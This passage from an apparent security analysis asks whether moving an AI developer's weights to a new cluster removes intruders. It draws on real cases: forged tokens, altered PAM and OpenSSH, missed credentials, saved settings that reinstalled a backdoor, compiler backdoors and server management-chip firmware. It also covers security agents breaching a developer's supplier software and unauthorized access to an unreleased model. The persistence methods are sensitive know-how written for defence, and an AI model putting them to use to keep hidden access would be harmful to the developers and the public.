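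Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 stole the key but could not tell the board how or when the theft happened, so how long the group had the key is unknown. In September 2023 the company published an explanation involving a crash dump, a snapshot that a computer saves when a program fails. It later found no dump containing the key and corrected the explanation in March 2024. If the group stole the key in 2021, it had a working key for two years, but the theft may have happened only weeks before the key was used. The case proves that a key can keep working long after it was meant to be retired, but it doesn't prove that an intruder had the key for that whole time.

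Microsoft suspects a connection with an earlier intrusion by Storm-0558, although it has no direct evidence. The earlier intrusion is a clearer example of carry-over than the forged tokens. In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had compromised an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer a company login, which the engineer used on the compromised device. The intruders captured a login token there and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network in 2021.

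This closely resembles the laptop in the invented case, because Microsoft issued new, valid credentials to someone whose device the intruders already controlled.

Groups like this one deliberately look for login systems. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. According to the board, that group tried to find out which engineers worked on login code, how companies deployed their login systems and where they managed the keys.

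Microsoft ended Storm-0558's use of the forged tokens in late June 2023 by invalidating the key. The group switched almost immediately to phishing, which Microsoft took as a sign that the old method no longer worked. Replacing the key was enough, and Microsoft did not need new data centers.

### Ten years inside an isolated network

In the longest of these intrusions, which involved no forged tokens, a group called Velvet Ant, also linked to China, spent nearly ten years in the internal network of an unnamed organisation. The security firm Sygnia published its investigation of the intrusion, known as Operation Highland, in June 2026. The earliest traces dated from 2016. The affected part of the network had no direct internet connection. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the intruders reached it by taking over web servers connected to the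 internet and using them to pass commands further inside.

Once there, Velvet Ant changed the software that decided who could log in. Linux servers check passwords with components called Pluggable Authentication Modules (PAM). The intruders replaced the main module on many machines with altered copies. Some accepted a secret password of the intruders' choosing, some recorded the names and passwords that staff typed, and some did both. Sygnia found nine versions, each built in a separate environment, which suggests a well-resourced group. (PAM can also stand for privileged access management, a kind of product that guards administrators' accounts. A version of that name appears by mistake in Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*.)

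The intruders also altered OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to a Linux server from another machine. The altered programs recorded passwords from incoming and outgoing connections and the commands people typed. The intruders could switch off the recording for their own sessions.

Velvet Ant's remaining layer of access was much simpler. Each account on a Linux server can have a file called authorized_keys, which lists the keys that open the account without a password. The file is usually in the user's home directory, according to *Account Manipulation*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Velvet Ant added its own keys to these files, and those keys would have kept working even if every employee had changed passwords.

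Removing the altered modules alone would have left the altered OpenSSH programs and the added keys in place. New passwords were of little use while the login software was recording them, so The Hacker News (2026) advised victims to remove the altered software before changing any passwords.

Removing it was dangerous because administrators needed the same software to reach the servers. A replacement that did not match a server exactly could lock them out of a system the organisation depended on. The servers ran several kinds and versions of Linux, and most of those in the affected part of the network had no internet access, so they could not download clean software. Sygnia built a lab to test the replacements, examined each server before the change, and checked immediately afterwards that people could still log in. It also prepared ways to undo the changes.

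In *AI Autopsy*, Muncaster (2026) reports that Chen Tiktin, who leads Sygnia's incident response team, recommended keeping offline copies of critical networks for recovery. But at this organisation, any copy made in the previous ten years might also have contained the altered software.

Operation Highland shows that an intruder can persist for years where the login software stays the same. It is not evidence that access survives a rebuild, because neither Mitchell nor Help Net Security reports that the organisation rebuilt or replaced servers while the intruders were present. The mix of older and newer Linux systems, with older and newer versions of the altered OpenSSH software, hints that some servers may have been added during those years. If so, the intruders could have used recorded passwords to spread to them, but this is a guess.

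The case also weakens the argument for a clean break less than ten years of access might suggest, because Velvet Ant's altered software was on particular servers. A developer that opened a new cluster, installed clean copies of Linux and retired the old machines would have removed that software without having to find it or do replacement work as risky as Sygnia's.

The way engineers move to a new cluster can let an intruder in. If an engineer logs in to it from an old server, perhaps to copy data across, and an intruder has altered that server's OpenSSH software, the software can record the password for the new cluster. An engineer who copies home directories to the new cluster may also copy the intruder's keys, in which case the simplest of Velvet Ant's three layers would be the only one to survive the move intact.

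### What stronger login systems would stop

Leading AI developers probably protect their logins better than many of these victims did, judging by Anthropic's controls on its weights. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that at least one major cloud provider already used each of the technical defences it recommended after Storm-0558, so those defences are practical.

The table compares these defences against three ways an intruder can abuse single sign-on: stealing a token issued to a real employee, stealing the signing key and forging tokens, and altering the identity provider's server, as in MagicWeb.

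| Defence | Stolen employee token | Stolen signing key | Altered identity server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key held in hardware | No effect | Prevents copying of the key | No effect |
| Device checks by the identity provider | Partial | No effect | No effect |
| Short-lived tokens | Limits use to the token's lifetime | No effect | No effect |
| Tokens bound to one session or request | Stops use elsewhere | No effect | No effect |
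| Record of every token issued | No effect | Stops forged tokens | Probably no effect |
| Frequent replacement of the signing key | Little effect | Ends forgery at the next replacement | No effect |
| Separate identity provider for weight clusters | Stops tokens from the office provider | Stops forgery with the office provider's key | Stops tokens from an altered office server |

A hardware security module is a device that holds the signing key and signs tokens on request without releasing the key. An intruder who reaches the login server cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere, but may still be able to make the module sign tokens, as the server normally does. The company can end this forgery by removing the intruder from the server. The physical security keys that staff carry prove a person's identity at login and do not protect the provider's signing key.

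Short lifetimes limit how long an intruder can use a stolen token, but they help little if the intruder has stolen the key that signs tokens. In one widely used format, tokens last an hour by default. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020), an intruder with the key can forge a token with any lifetime and any permissions. Rejecting tokens with unusually long lifetimes would help little, because the intruder could forge a new one every hour. Hourly reauthentication, one of Anthropic's controls, fails in the same way if the cluster accepts a signed token as proof that the user has reauthenticated.

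Device checks stop an attacker who has tricked an employee out of a password from using it on an unknown machine. But if only the identity provider makes these checks, an attacker who forges a token bypasses them. If the cluster also checks the device or network that a connection comes from, a forged token alone is not enough. Anthropic's rule that privileged operations must come from approved locations may work this way, depending on where Anthropic checks the location.

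Attackers still steal employees' tokens largely by phishing. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described attackers who told employees to set up a passkey, a login method designed to resist phishing. The attackers then led them to a fake login page that captured passwords and tokens, or got them to approve the attacker's own login. If the employee used a personal phone, the company's device records might contain no sign of the attack. Binding tokens to a particular session would make captured ones useless on the attacker's machine. It would do much less against malicious software on an approved laptop, because that software can act while the employee is logged in.

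Google changed its login systems after Operation Aurora so that, as far as possible, it records each token it issues and can reject a token with no record. The board noted that this is not possible for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system, which could include a training cluster that a developer rents from a different company. The developer can still compare the cluster's logins with the identity provider's records afterwards. CISA recommended this after SolarWinds, because a login with no matching record may be a forgery. An altered server like the one in MagicWeb would defeat both methods if it recorded the intruder's tokens as usual.

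A separate identity provider for the clusters that hold weights is the only option that covers all three columns, and it does so only against intruders in the office system. It has its own server, signing key and accounts, and the weight clusters accept only its tokens. But if administrators manage it with their office accounts, an intruder who controls the office provider can take over the new one. An intruder who can read employees' email can also use emailed links for setting up or resetting a login to register in an employee's place. Registering people in person avoids this, as long as they do not then use a compromised laptop. A separate provider also gives administrators a second list of accounts to maintain, with more chances to miss one that should have been closed.

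If every new weight cluster uses the same identity provider, an intruder who gets into that provider can keep access from one cluster to the next. Separating the provider from office systems keeps office intruders away from the weights but does not prevent this. OpenAI's 2024 account described one identity system for a series of research environments, which would allow such persistence if it is still in use. To cut off the intruder, the developer would need to build a new provider for each generation, with new keys, and register staff again. That would cost far less than a data center, but opening a new cluster does not require it, so someone has to decide to do it, ideally as part of a planned removal.

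## Credentials, contractors and partners that outlast a move

A developer that built a new identity provider for every generation would still leave many ways into its systems, because software and suppliers often don't use the staff login page. A program that copies snapshots at night signs in with its own key. A contractor may sign in through their employer, and a supplier's product may hold a token that lets it read the company's messages. If an intruder has a copy of any of these credentials and the new environment accepts it, the second premise fails.

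### Why credentials outlive systems

An employee's account is usually closed when the employee leaves, but no similar event prompts anyone to close a service account. The engineer who set it up may move to another team or company while the software goes on using it. Years later, nobody may know which jobs depend on the account, and the surest way to find out is to switch it off and see what breaks. Most people would leave it alone if switching it off might break a training run on thousands of chips.

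Engineers also leave copies of keys in scripts and chat messages, for example when they are trying to get an experiment working or sharing a key with a colleague. Rotating a key means replacing it and invalidating the old one, so that every existing copy stops working. Until the company does this, an intruder may find a working key in places that it guards much less closely than its weights.

A move also creates new credentials. The software that copies data and code from the old cluster to the new one needs access to both, and engineers will be tempted to give it broad permissions because a transfer that stops halfway delays the training run. Leaving the software's account open after the transfer breaks nothing, so nobody has a reason to think of it again. An intruder in the old cluster who takes over this account can enter the new one with a valid credential.

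A new cluster starts with an empty list of accounts, and somebody has to add each credential before it works. This gives it an advantage over an old cluster, where a forgotten credential works until somebody cancels it. Engineers lose this advantage if they copy the old list across, or if a job fails on the first day and someone pastes in the old key to get it running. The empty list also doesn't affect access to the wiki, the chat system or the code repository, which are outside the cluster and stay in use.

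### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare, a US company that runs a worldwide network for delivering and protecting websites, had an intrusion in November 2023 that began with credentials like these. A breach that October at Okta, its supplier of login services, had exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Soon after the Okta breach, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues wrote in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the company's prompt response had contained the attack.

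Cloudflare meant to rotate every exposed credential but missed one access token and three service accounts because staff believed they were unused, as Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explained in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. The token belonged to Moveworks and one of the accounts to Smartsheet, both outside suppliers of business software. Another account gave access to Cloudflare's source code system, and the last to a separate environment with no customer data.

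The intruder began testing the credentials on November 14, nearly four weeks after Cloudflare discovered the Okta attack. They failed to get through Cloudflare's main login system, but they used the Moveworks token to get through the company's gateway and then the Smartsheet account to reach the internal wiki and bug-tracking system. They read 202 wiki pages and 36 of the more than two million bug tickets, including tickets about rotating secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

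The Smartsheet service account had administrator rights, which the intruder used on November 16 to create a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's. Prince and colleagues concluded that the intruder did this to keep access if Cloudflare removed the service account. Six days later the intruder installed a remote-control program on the server that ran these tools. The intruder looked through 120 code repositories and downloaded 76 to that server. Most of the 76 concerned backups, network management, remote access and the company's identity systems.

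The intruder used the same server to try to get into a data center in São Paulo that Cloudflare had not yet put into service. The case is unusually relevant to AI developers because old credentials brought the intruder within reach of a new site before it opened. The attempt was possible because Cloudflare had apparently left an access rule unenforced, but the São Paulo server denied the intruder access. The second premise therefore held for Cloudflare's new data center but not for its office tools.

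Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a state and wanted lasting, widespread access to its global network. It detected the intruder on November 23, when they added the Smartsheet account to a group of administrators and set off an automatic alert. Staff closed that account 35 minutes after the alert and found the fake employee account 48 minutes later. The intruder was still active the next morning, about 18 hours after losing the Smartsheet account, and Cloudflare then removed the remote-control program. Rotating the four credentials in October would probably have kept this intruder out. By late November it would not have been enough, because the intruder had created new access that was not on any list of exposed credentials.

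The clean-up took much of the technical staff's time from November 27 to January 5. Cloudflare rotated every production credential, more than 5,000 in all, and examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder. It wiped and reinstalled every machine in its global network. It also searched tickets and source code for stray secrets and looked for active but unused employee accounts. It sent the São Paulo equipment back to its makers, who found nothing, and replaced it anyway. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

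Few AI developers could copy the last of these measures, because it could mean returning 100,000 GPUs to the manufacturer after an attempted login. Wiping machines and rotating credentials are more practical, but Cloudflare did both because it knew about the intruder.

### How many credentials a company can afford to miss

Suppose a company tries to rotate 5,000 credentials and has a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding with each. On average it will miss 5,000 × 0.001 = 5. The chance that it misses none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

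The second figure assumes that the misses are independent, meaning that missing one credential doesn't make the company more likely to miss another. That is probably wrong, since Cloudflare missed all four of its credentials for the same reason. As with the four premises, a shared cause makes a round with no misses more likely, but also a round with many. The average of five doesn't depend on independence.

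A 99.9 percent success rate may be realistic even for a company with a good security team, since Cloudflare probably rotated close to that share of its exposed credentials. Prince and colleagues wrote that the four it missed were among "thousands" but gave no exact number. If there were 4,000, the rate was exactly 99.9 percent.

A credential that the company misses during rotation helps an intruder only if the intruder has a copy, so the number the intruder holds matters more than the total number that exist. The table shows the chance that at least one of the intruder's credentials still works after the company has tried to rotate everything, again assuming that misses are independent.

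| Credentials the intruder holds | 99% success with each | 99.9% success with each | 99.99% success with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39% |

An intruder with a few stolen keys will probably lose them all if the company is thorough, but one who has copied a large store of secrets, or broken into a supplier that holds them, will probably keep some. To have a 90 percent chance of revoking all of 5,000 stolen secrets, the company would have to miss no more than about one in 47,000 on average. A company is unlikely to achieve that by having people work through a list.

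Credentials that expire on their own, like the permissions OpenAI described in 2024, are a better solution, though how much they help depends on their lifetime. The Cloudflare intruder waited 27 days after Cloudflare discovered the breach. If the four credentials had expired 90 days after issue, and their ages at discovery were random, each would have had a 70 percent chance of still working after that wait. With a 30-day lifetime, the chance would have been 10 percent. But if model generations came every six months, even a 90-day limit would end a stolen credential before the next generation. The limit fails if the intruder controls the software that renews credentials, or uses the time to create new access, as the Cloudflare intruder did within two days of first logging in.

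### Secrets in stolen email

Microsoft had a similar problem that winter with secrets that its staff and customers had sent by email. In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's current name for the Russian group behind the SolarWinds hack, got into an old test account by guessing passwords, according to Microsoft (2024). From there the group reached the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, about seven weeks after it began.

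The intruders got from a test account to executive email through an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems, according to Microsoft's (2024) guidance for other companies. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. The intruders took over the application and created more of their own. An application can keep its permissions after the account that created it is closed, so closing the test account would not necessarily have ended their access.

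Once a new cluster opens, an AI developer's previous one may become like the old test environment in the Microsoft case. Few people would use it or watch it closely, but its programs might still have permissions granted when it was important. The first premise requires the developer to retire such systems, and the case suggests that the developer should also look for permissions those systems hold elsewhere.

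In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the intruders had reached its source code. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that in recent weeks the group had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The group was trying out secrets of several kinds, and in February it increased some parts of the attack, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold from January.

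Some of the secrets belonged to Microsoft's customers, who had emailed them to the company. A US government directive, described in CSIAC's *ED 24-02*, warned that the group was using these login details, or trying to, to get into customers' systems. A customer could therefore be at risk even if no intruder had entered its own network. The same applies to an AI developer that emails a password to a cloud partner while they set up a cluster.

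Microsoft did not say how many of the attempts succeeded, or whether the intruders still had any other access when they used the secrets. The case is still good evidence that what intruders take can remain useful to them after they are discovered. Microsoft had to search the stolen messages for secrets and warn their owners while the intruders were searching the same messages.

An intruder who can still read the developer's messages has an even bigger advantage. If the developer creates a completely new set of credentials for its next cluster, and an engineer sends one to a colleague over a chat system the intruder can read, the intruder can use it to get in on the first day.

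### Staff who leave and staff who join

Frontier developers hire and lose a lot of people, and they should close each person's account when they leave. If an intruder was using that account, closing it removes a foothold. Staff turnover is therefore a little like a new cluster, because both are routine changes that might shut an intruder out by accident.

Staff turnover does not often cut off an intruder's stolen logins. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of a developer's staff leave each year at a steady rate. After six months, a stolen login still has an 89 percent chance of belonging to a current employee, and an intruder with three such logins has about a one in a thousand chance of having lost all of them to turnover. A single login would have a 50 percent chance of closing within six months only if three-quarters of the staff left every year. Password changes and expiring sessions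 will usually end a stolen login much sooner than a resignation will.

An engineer who leaves may also keep some access. The company can shut the engineer's account, but the engineer may have created service accounts that software still needs, and may remember keys that the whole team shares. Removing a leaver's access properly would include rotating those keys, which is much more work than closing one account and has to happen while the team is short of a person.

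A growing company opens more accounts than it closes. Some new accounts may go to people whose devices are already compromised, which is how an intruder got into Microsoft after it bought Affirmed Networks. Others may go to people who have loyalties elsewhere or develop them later.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a listening device in a conference room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. The engineer had worked there since July 2025, according to the Justice Department announcement *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (reposted by CFW, 2026). In that time, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, probably carried out more than one large training run, and presumably gave the engineer any new logins the job required.

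The engineer has not been convicted. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit the engineer, who replied that they would not leave OpenAI until their stock vested. If that is true, an incentive meant to retain valuable staff also kept this employee in place. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

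The alleged device needed no login to any cluster. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, and they would presumably have kept using it no matter where OpenAI trained its next model. A recording might reveal research results or plans for a new site, though it would not contain the weights.

### Contractors who keep their permissions

Contractors and partner companies bring in people the developer does not directly hire or supervise. A developer may change its cloud partner but keep the same firms to test its models or supply its training data. In April 2026, one such arrangement reportedly gave outsiders access to a new Anthropic model on the day the company announced it.

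Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and offered it to about 40 companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the evidence also included screenshots and a live demonstration.

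One member of the group worked for a contractor and already had permission to use Anthropic's models and software for evaluating them. According to Bloomberg passages quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group guessed the new model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. A breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies training services to several leading developers, had revealed details of that format. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

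Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that the activity went further. It did not confirm how the group got in. The demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group could use Mythos, but the story about the address depends on one unnamed person who may have belonged to the group.

If the story is right, the contractor's permission and the group's knowledge of addresses both carried over from older models to a new one, regardless of where Anthropic had trained Mythos or whether it had rewritten its code. A company can easily overlook its naming habits in a move. It can choose unpredictable addresses, but checking each person's permission for each model is better protection, because knowing the address is then not enough to gain access.

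Using a model is different from copying its weights. The group could send requests to Mythos, but nothing in the reports suggests that it could download the model. To make Anthropic less likely to notice, the group avoided requests about hacking and mostly asked for things like simple websites.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos. He also told Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, China already had (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). His claim about China goes well beyond the evidence, because the forum members had a contractor among them and their success doesn't show that anyone else had the same help.

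### Business software that stays connected

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup in Anthropic's program for researchers who report security flaws, got into Anthropic's internal systems through software from outside suppliers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into sales, personnel and IT systems, and that they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. According to Anthropic, the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

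Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got in, but the two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits from alarming results, and Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off access the same day.

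Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but acknowledged that outside applications are a difficult problem for every company. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's reporting, includes these comments and reports that Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the suppliers' products.

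That failure counts in the developer's favour. Cathedral could not break the software Anthropic had written, and when it got in another way, it still did not reach the weights. The Cloudflare intruder likewise got into the office tools but not the global network. In both cases, the intruder used a supplier's product to reach systems that a company keeps from year to year, and separate protections stopped it from going further. The second premise is therefore more likely to hold for a well-separated weight cluster than for the rest of the company.

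An intruder in the office systems can still wait for a new cluster. Slack messages and meeting transcripts may reveal when it will open and who is setting it up, and they may contain a key that somebody shared. Anthropic switched off the affected products until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. Switching them back on was reasonable, since staff need the software for their work, but the same products will probably still have access to the company's systems in January, when Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model.

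## Code, configuration and hardware brought into the new environment

The third premise is that engineers never install anything in the new cluster that the intruder has altered. If they do, the intruder can get in even after the developer cancels every credential the intruder holds. Engineers bring existing compilers, saved settings and packaged software into a new training cluster, and they mostly trust the software inside each server's chips without checking it.

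### A hidden change that survives a rebuild

A compiler turns the source code people write into an executable that a computer runs. Engineers normally look for hidden changes by reading the source code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how this can fail. He altered a compiler in three steps.

1. Thompson added code to the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted a secret password.
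2. Thompson added more code so that, whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both changes into that version.
3. Thompson installed the altered compiler and put the original source code back.

After that, anyone who read the source code of the compiler or the login program would have found nothing wrong. Rebuilding both from clean source did not help, because the altered compiler did the rebuilding.

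Russ Cox got the original backdoor code from Thompson, 99 lines and a 20-line script, and ran it on a simulated Unix system (*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, 2023). He rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and the secret password still worked.

In the mid-1970s Thompson had also got another group at Bell Labs to copy the altered compiler. A bug made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually broke the mechanism, but according to Thompson they never worked out what they had found.

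That was a demonstration on colleagues, but criminals have attacked compilers too. Notes from NYU describe Win32.Induc.A, a worm identified in 2009 that attacked the Delphi compiler and inserted code into the programs the compiler built. A worm spreads to whatever machines it can reach, so this is not an example of a spy using a compiler to stay inside one company.

For an AI developer, new source code is only as trustworthy as the old tools that build it. This also applies to Python, the language of most training code. An interpreter runs Python without a separate compiling step, but *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) points out that the interpreter is itself a compiled program, so the attacker can hide the change there.

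A rewrite does remove some hidden changes. Thompson's compiler searched for an exact line of text in the login program, and would have inserted nothing if that line had been reworded. An intruder who targets a particular line of training code will probably lose access when engineers replace it, as they often do. Targeting the interpreter or a standard library would work better, because the developer keeps those.

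### Wheeler's check

David A. Wheeler's dissertation describes a way to detect an altered compiler. The check needs the suspect compiler (A), its source code (S), and a second compiler from an independent source (T). If A normally builds itself, the check has three steps.

1. Use T to compile S. The result, B, should behave just as A does, although the two files will look different because different compilers made them. B cannot contain anything that A would have inserted, since A had no part in making it.
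2. Use B to compile S again. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

X(S) is the executable that compiler X produces from source code S. The method compiles S with T to get B = T(S), then checks whether B(S) = A. If they are equal, A matches its source code, provided T is sound. Wheeler proved this formally and tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large, widely used compiler.

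T can be slow and simple, because the developer needs it only for the check. The developer also does not need to be sure that T is clean. Cox explains that if the results match, either both compilers are clean or an attacker has altered both in the same way, which is much less likely when they come from independent sources. A developer that takes both from the same internal store loses much of this protection, because an intruder with access to the store could have altered both.

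A mismatch is harder to interpret. Compilers often write the time, a file name or the current directory into the executable, so two untampered builds of the same source can differ. The developer first has to remove these differences so that the same source always gives exactly the same executable, which is the aim of reproducible builds. Even then, a match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code. An intruder may have hidden something in the source code itself, where only a careful reader would find it.

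### Saved settings that infected replacement devices

The closest known parallel to a failed clean break involved Email Security Gateways, devices sold by the US security company Barracuda to scan customers' incoming email. From October 2022, a group known as UNC4841 sent emails with attachments that exploited a previously unknown flaw in these devices. Barracuda hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*, Mandiant's Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) attributed the campaign to espionage in support of China.

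Barracuda discovered the intrusions on May 19, 2023 and began releasing fixes within days. The group changed its malware almost at once. Between May 22 and 24 it was active against victims in at least 16 countries. On June 6 Barracuda told customers to replace compromised devices, regardless of which updates they had installed. Caitlin Condon of the security firm Rapid7 called the advice "fairly stunning" and thought it implied malware so deep in the device that wiping would not remove it (Krebs on Security, 2023).

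But the group had found an easier way to survive a replacement. Mandiant's *Chinese Espionage Operations Targeting The Visibility Gap* (2024) describes a backdoor called DEPTHCHARGE, which the group began installing about a week after Barracuda's first public notice. The intruders hid part of it in the database that held the device's settings. A customer who received a clean replacement would naturally load it with the settings exported from the old device, which reinstalled the backdoor.

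Few victims had the DEPTHCHARGE backdoor. TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks* (2023) reports that about 5 percent of all the devices were compromised and that Mandiant found DEPTHCHARGE on about 2.64 percent of those, or roughly one in 760 of all devices. Rapid7's (2023) estimate of about 11,000 internet-connected devices, which may be too high, would mean that about 550 were compromised and about 15 had DEPTHCHARGE. Probably even fewer infected a replacement device, because some owners would not have restored their old settings. Mandiant says only that this happened in a "small number of cases".

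These low numbers are not very reassuring for an AI developer, because the group chose its targets, which included US and foreign government bodies and technology companies. Mandiant also saw the group deploy the backdoor faster to targets that appeared to be high-value after Barracuda announced the replacement plan. An intruder who reads an AI developer's messages may get months of notice that a new cluster is planned, compared with the days of notice that Barracuda's customers gave.

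The case also partly supports making a clean break. Barracuda's security chief, Riaz Lakhani, told Cybersecurity Dive that the patch had fully fixed the original flaw, and neither Barracuda nor Mandiant saw anyone exploit it successfully afterwards. An owner who set up the new device by hand should therefore have been safe from DEPTHCHARGE. For a training cluster, that would mean writing the settings from scratch, or at least reviewing them line by line, instead of loading an export from the old system.

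But it would not have dealt with everything the group took. TechTarget reports that the intruders found passwords in messages stored on the devices and used some of them to open victims' mailboxes on the first attempt.

F5 makes devices that manage network traffic. According to its *Inspecting a UCS file from a compromised BIG-IP*, the saved configuration leaves out startup scripts by default, so malware that relies on those scripts usually doesn't survive a restore onto a fresh installation. Customers have cleaned devices this way, but F5 does not recommend it because it is not certain enough to work. The saved files do include settings for the login modules that Velvet Ant replaced in Operation Highland.

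### The chip that a wipe does not reach

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main circuit board that lets administrators repair or reinstall the server remotely. Slides from Black Hat (2026), a security conference, show that it has its own memory and storage and runs whenever the server is connected to power, even if the server is switched off. Its software, called firmware, is stored on the chip, so erasing the server's disks does not change it.

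In February 2019 the hardware security company Eclypsium published a test of whether firmware changes survive when a rented server passes to a new customer. Its researchers rented a whole server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, made a harmless one-bit change to a comment in the management chip's firmware, and added a user account to the chip. They returned the server, then rented others from a different customer account until they got the same machine, which they identified by its serial number. IBM had removed the added user account, but the altered firmware was still there and the chip's main password had not changed. Eclypsium named the weakness Cloudborne and said that other providers probably had it too.

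IBM acknowledged the day before publication that an attacker with access to a server could overwrite this firmware, Tech Monitor reported. IBM rated the problem low severity, while Eclypsium rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium wrote that IBM now appeared to be fixing it, although the researchers had seen no sign of a fix as late as February 16. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All*, the researchers wanted providers to renew the firmware between customers, both on the management chip and in the software that starts the server.

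The risk grows with the number of servers a customer rents. Suppose an attacker has altered ten of a provider's 10,000 servers and the provider doesn't renew the firmware. A customer who rents one server at random has a 0.1 percent chance of getting an altered one. If an AI developer rents 1,000 servers at random, each altered server has a 10 percent chance of being among them, so the chance that the developer gets at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

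Developers that train on newly built hardware avoid the risk that earlier tenants tampered with it. They face a similar risk if they move servers into the new cluster from an old one. If an intruder altered the servers' chips in the old cluster, wiping the disks before the move would not undo the changes.

Research in 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to think server management chips have become safe. Most of it concerns data-center servers in general, but AI servers use the same kind of chip.

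NVIDIA, whose GPUs many AI developers use, reports in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* that its researchers found 18 flaws in the controllers' firmware and built nine working exploits. It warned that a compromised controller could give lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines. Some of these findings may date from 2023 or earlier, since slides from the 2026 DEF CON conference list a 2023 NVIDIA talk on 18 such flaws.

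In 2025, researchers at the security firm Binarly found two flaws in firmware from Supermicro, which made the server in Eclypsium's test. TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025) reports that the flaws effectively revived a problem patched earlier that year. The flaws were in the part of the firmware that checks whether an update is genuine, which buyers rely on to keep altered firmware out.

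In *Lights Out BMC Research*, the security company runZero describes flaws it found in several major makers' management chips. The flaws may let an attacker cross the barriers between separate networks, which could matter a great deal to a developer that depends on such barriers to protect its weights. In July 2026, Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* reported more than 36,000 chips that were reachable from the internet and had a flaw known for 13 years. A careful developer would keep its management chips off the internet, but an intruder already inside the network may still be able to reach them.

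All of this research is about what an attacker could do, and known attacks are much rarer. The DEF CON slides list one implant, iLOBleed, reported in 2021 in a management chip from Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The Google Threat Intelligence Group has described malware that changed how SonicWall remote-access devices start up, so that the intruders kept their access. In both cases the attackers worked below the level a normal clean-up reaches, but neither case shows access passing to a new owner or machine, as the firmware change did in the Cloudborne test.

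Few cases are known, but that is only moderately comforting because few people look for them. Lee, Park and Shin note in *Empirical Study on BMC Firmware Vulnerabilities* that researchers have done little work on the security of BMC firmware.

An attacker could also alter new equipment at the factory or in transit. This would be a new intrusion made possible by the move, rather than a foothold carried over from the old environment. A developer installing 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, receives 12,500 servers, each with a management chip, and can hardly take them all apart. But the attacker must know which shipment is going to the developer, and an altered chip is of little use if the management network has no route out.

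### What else a new cluster imports

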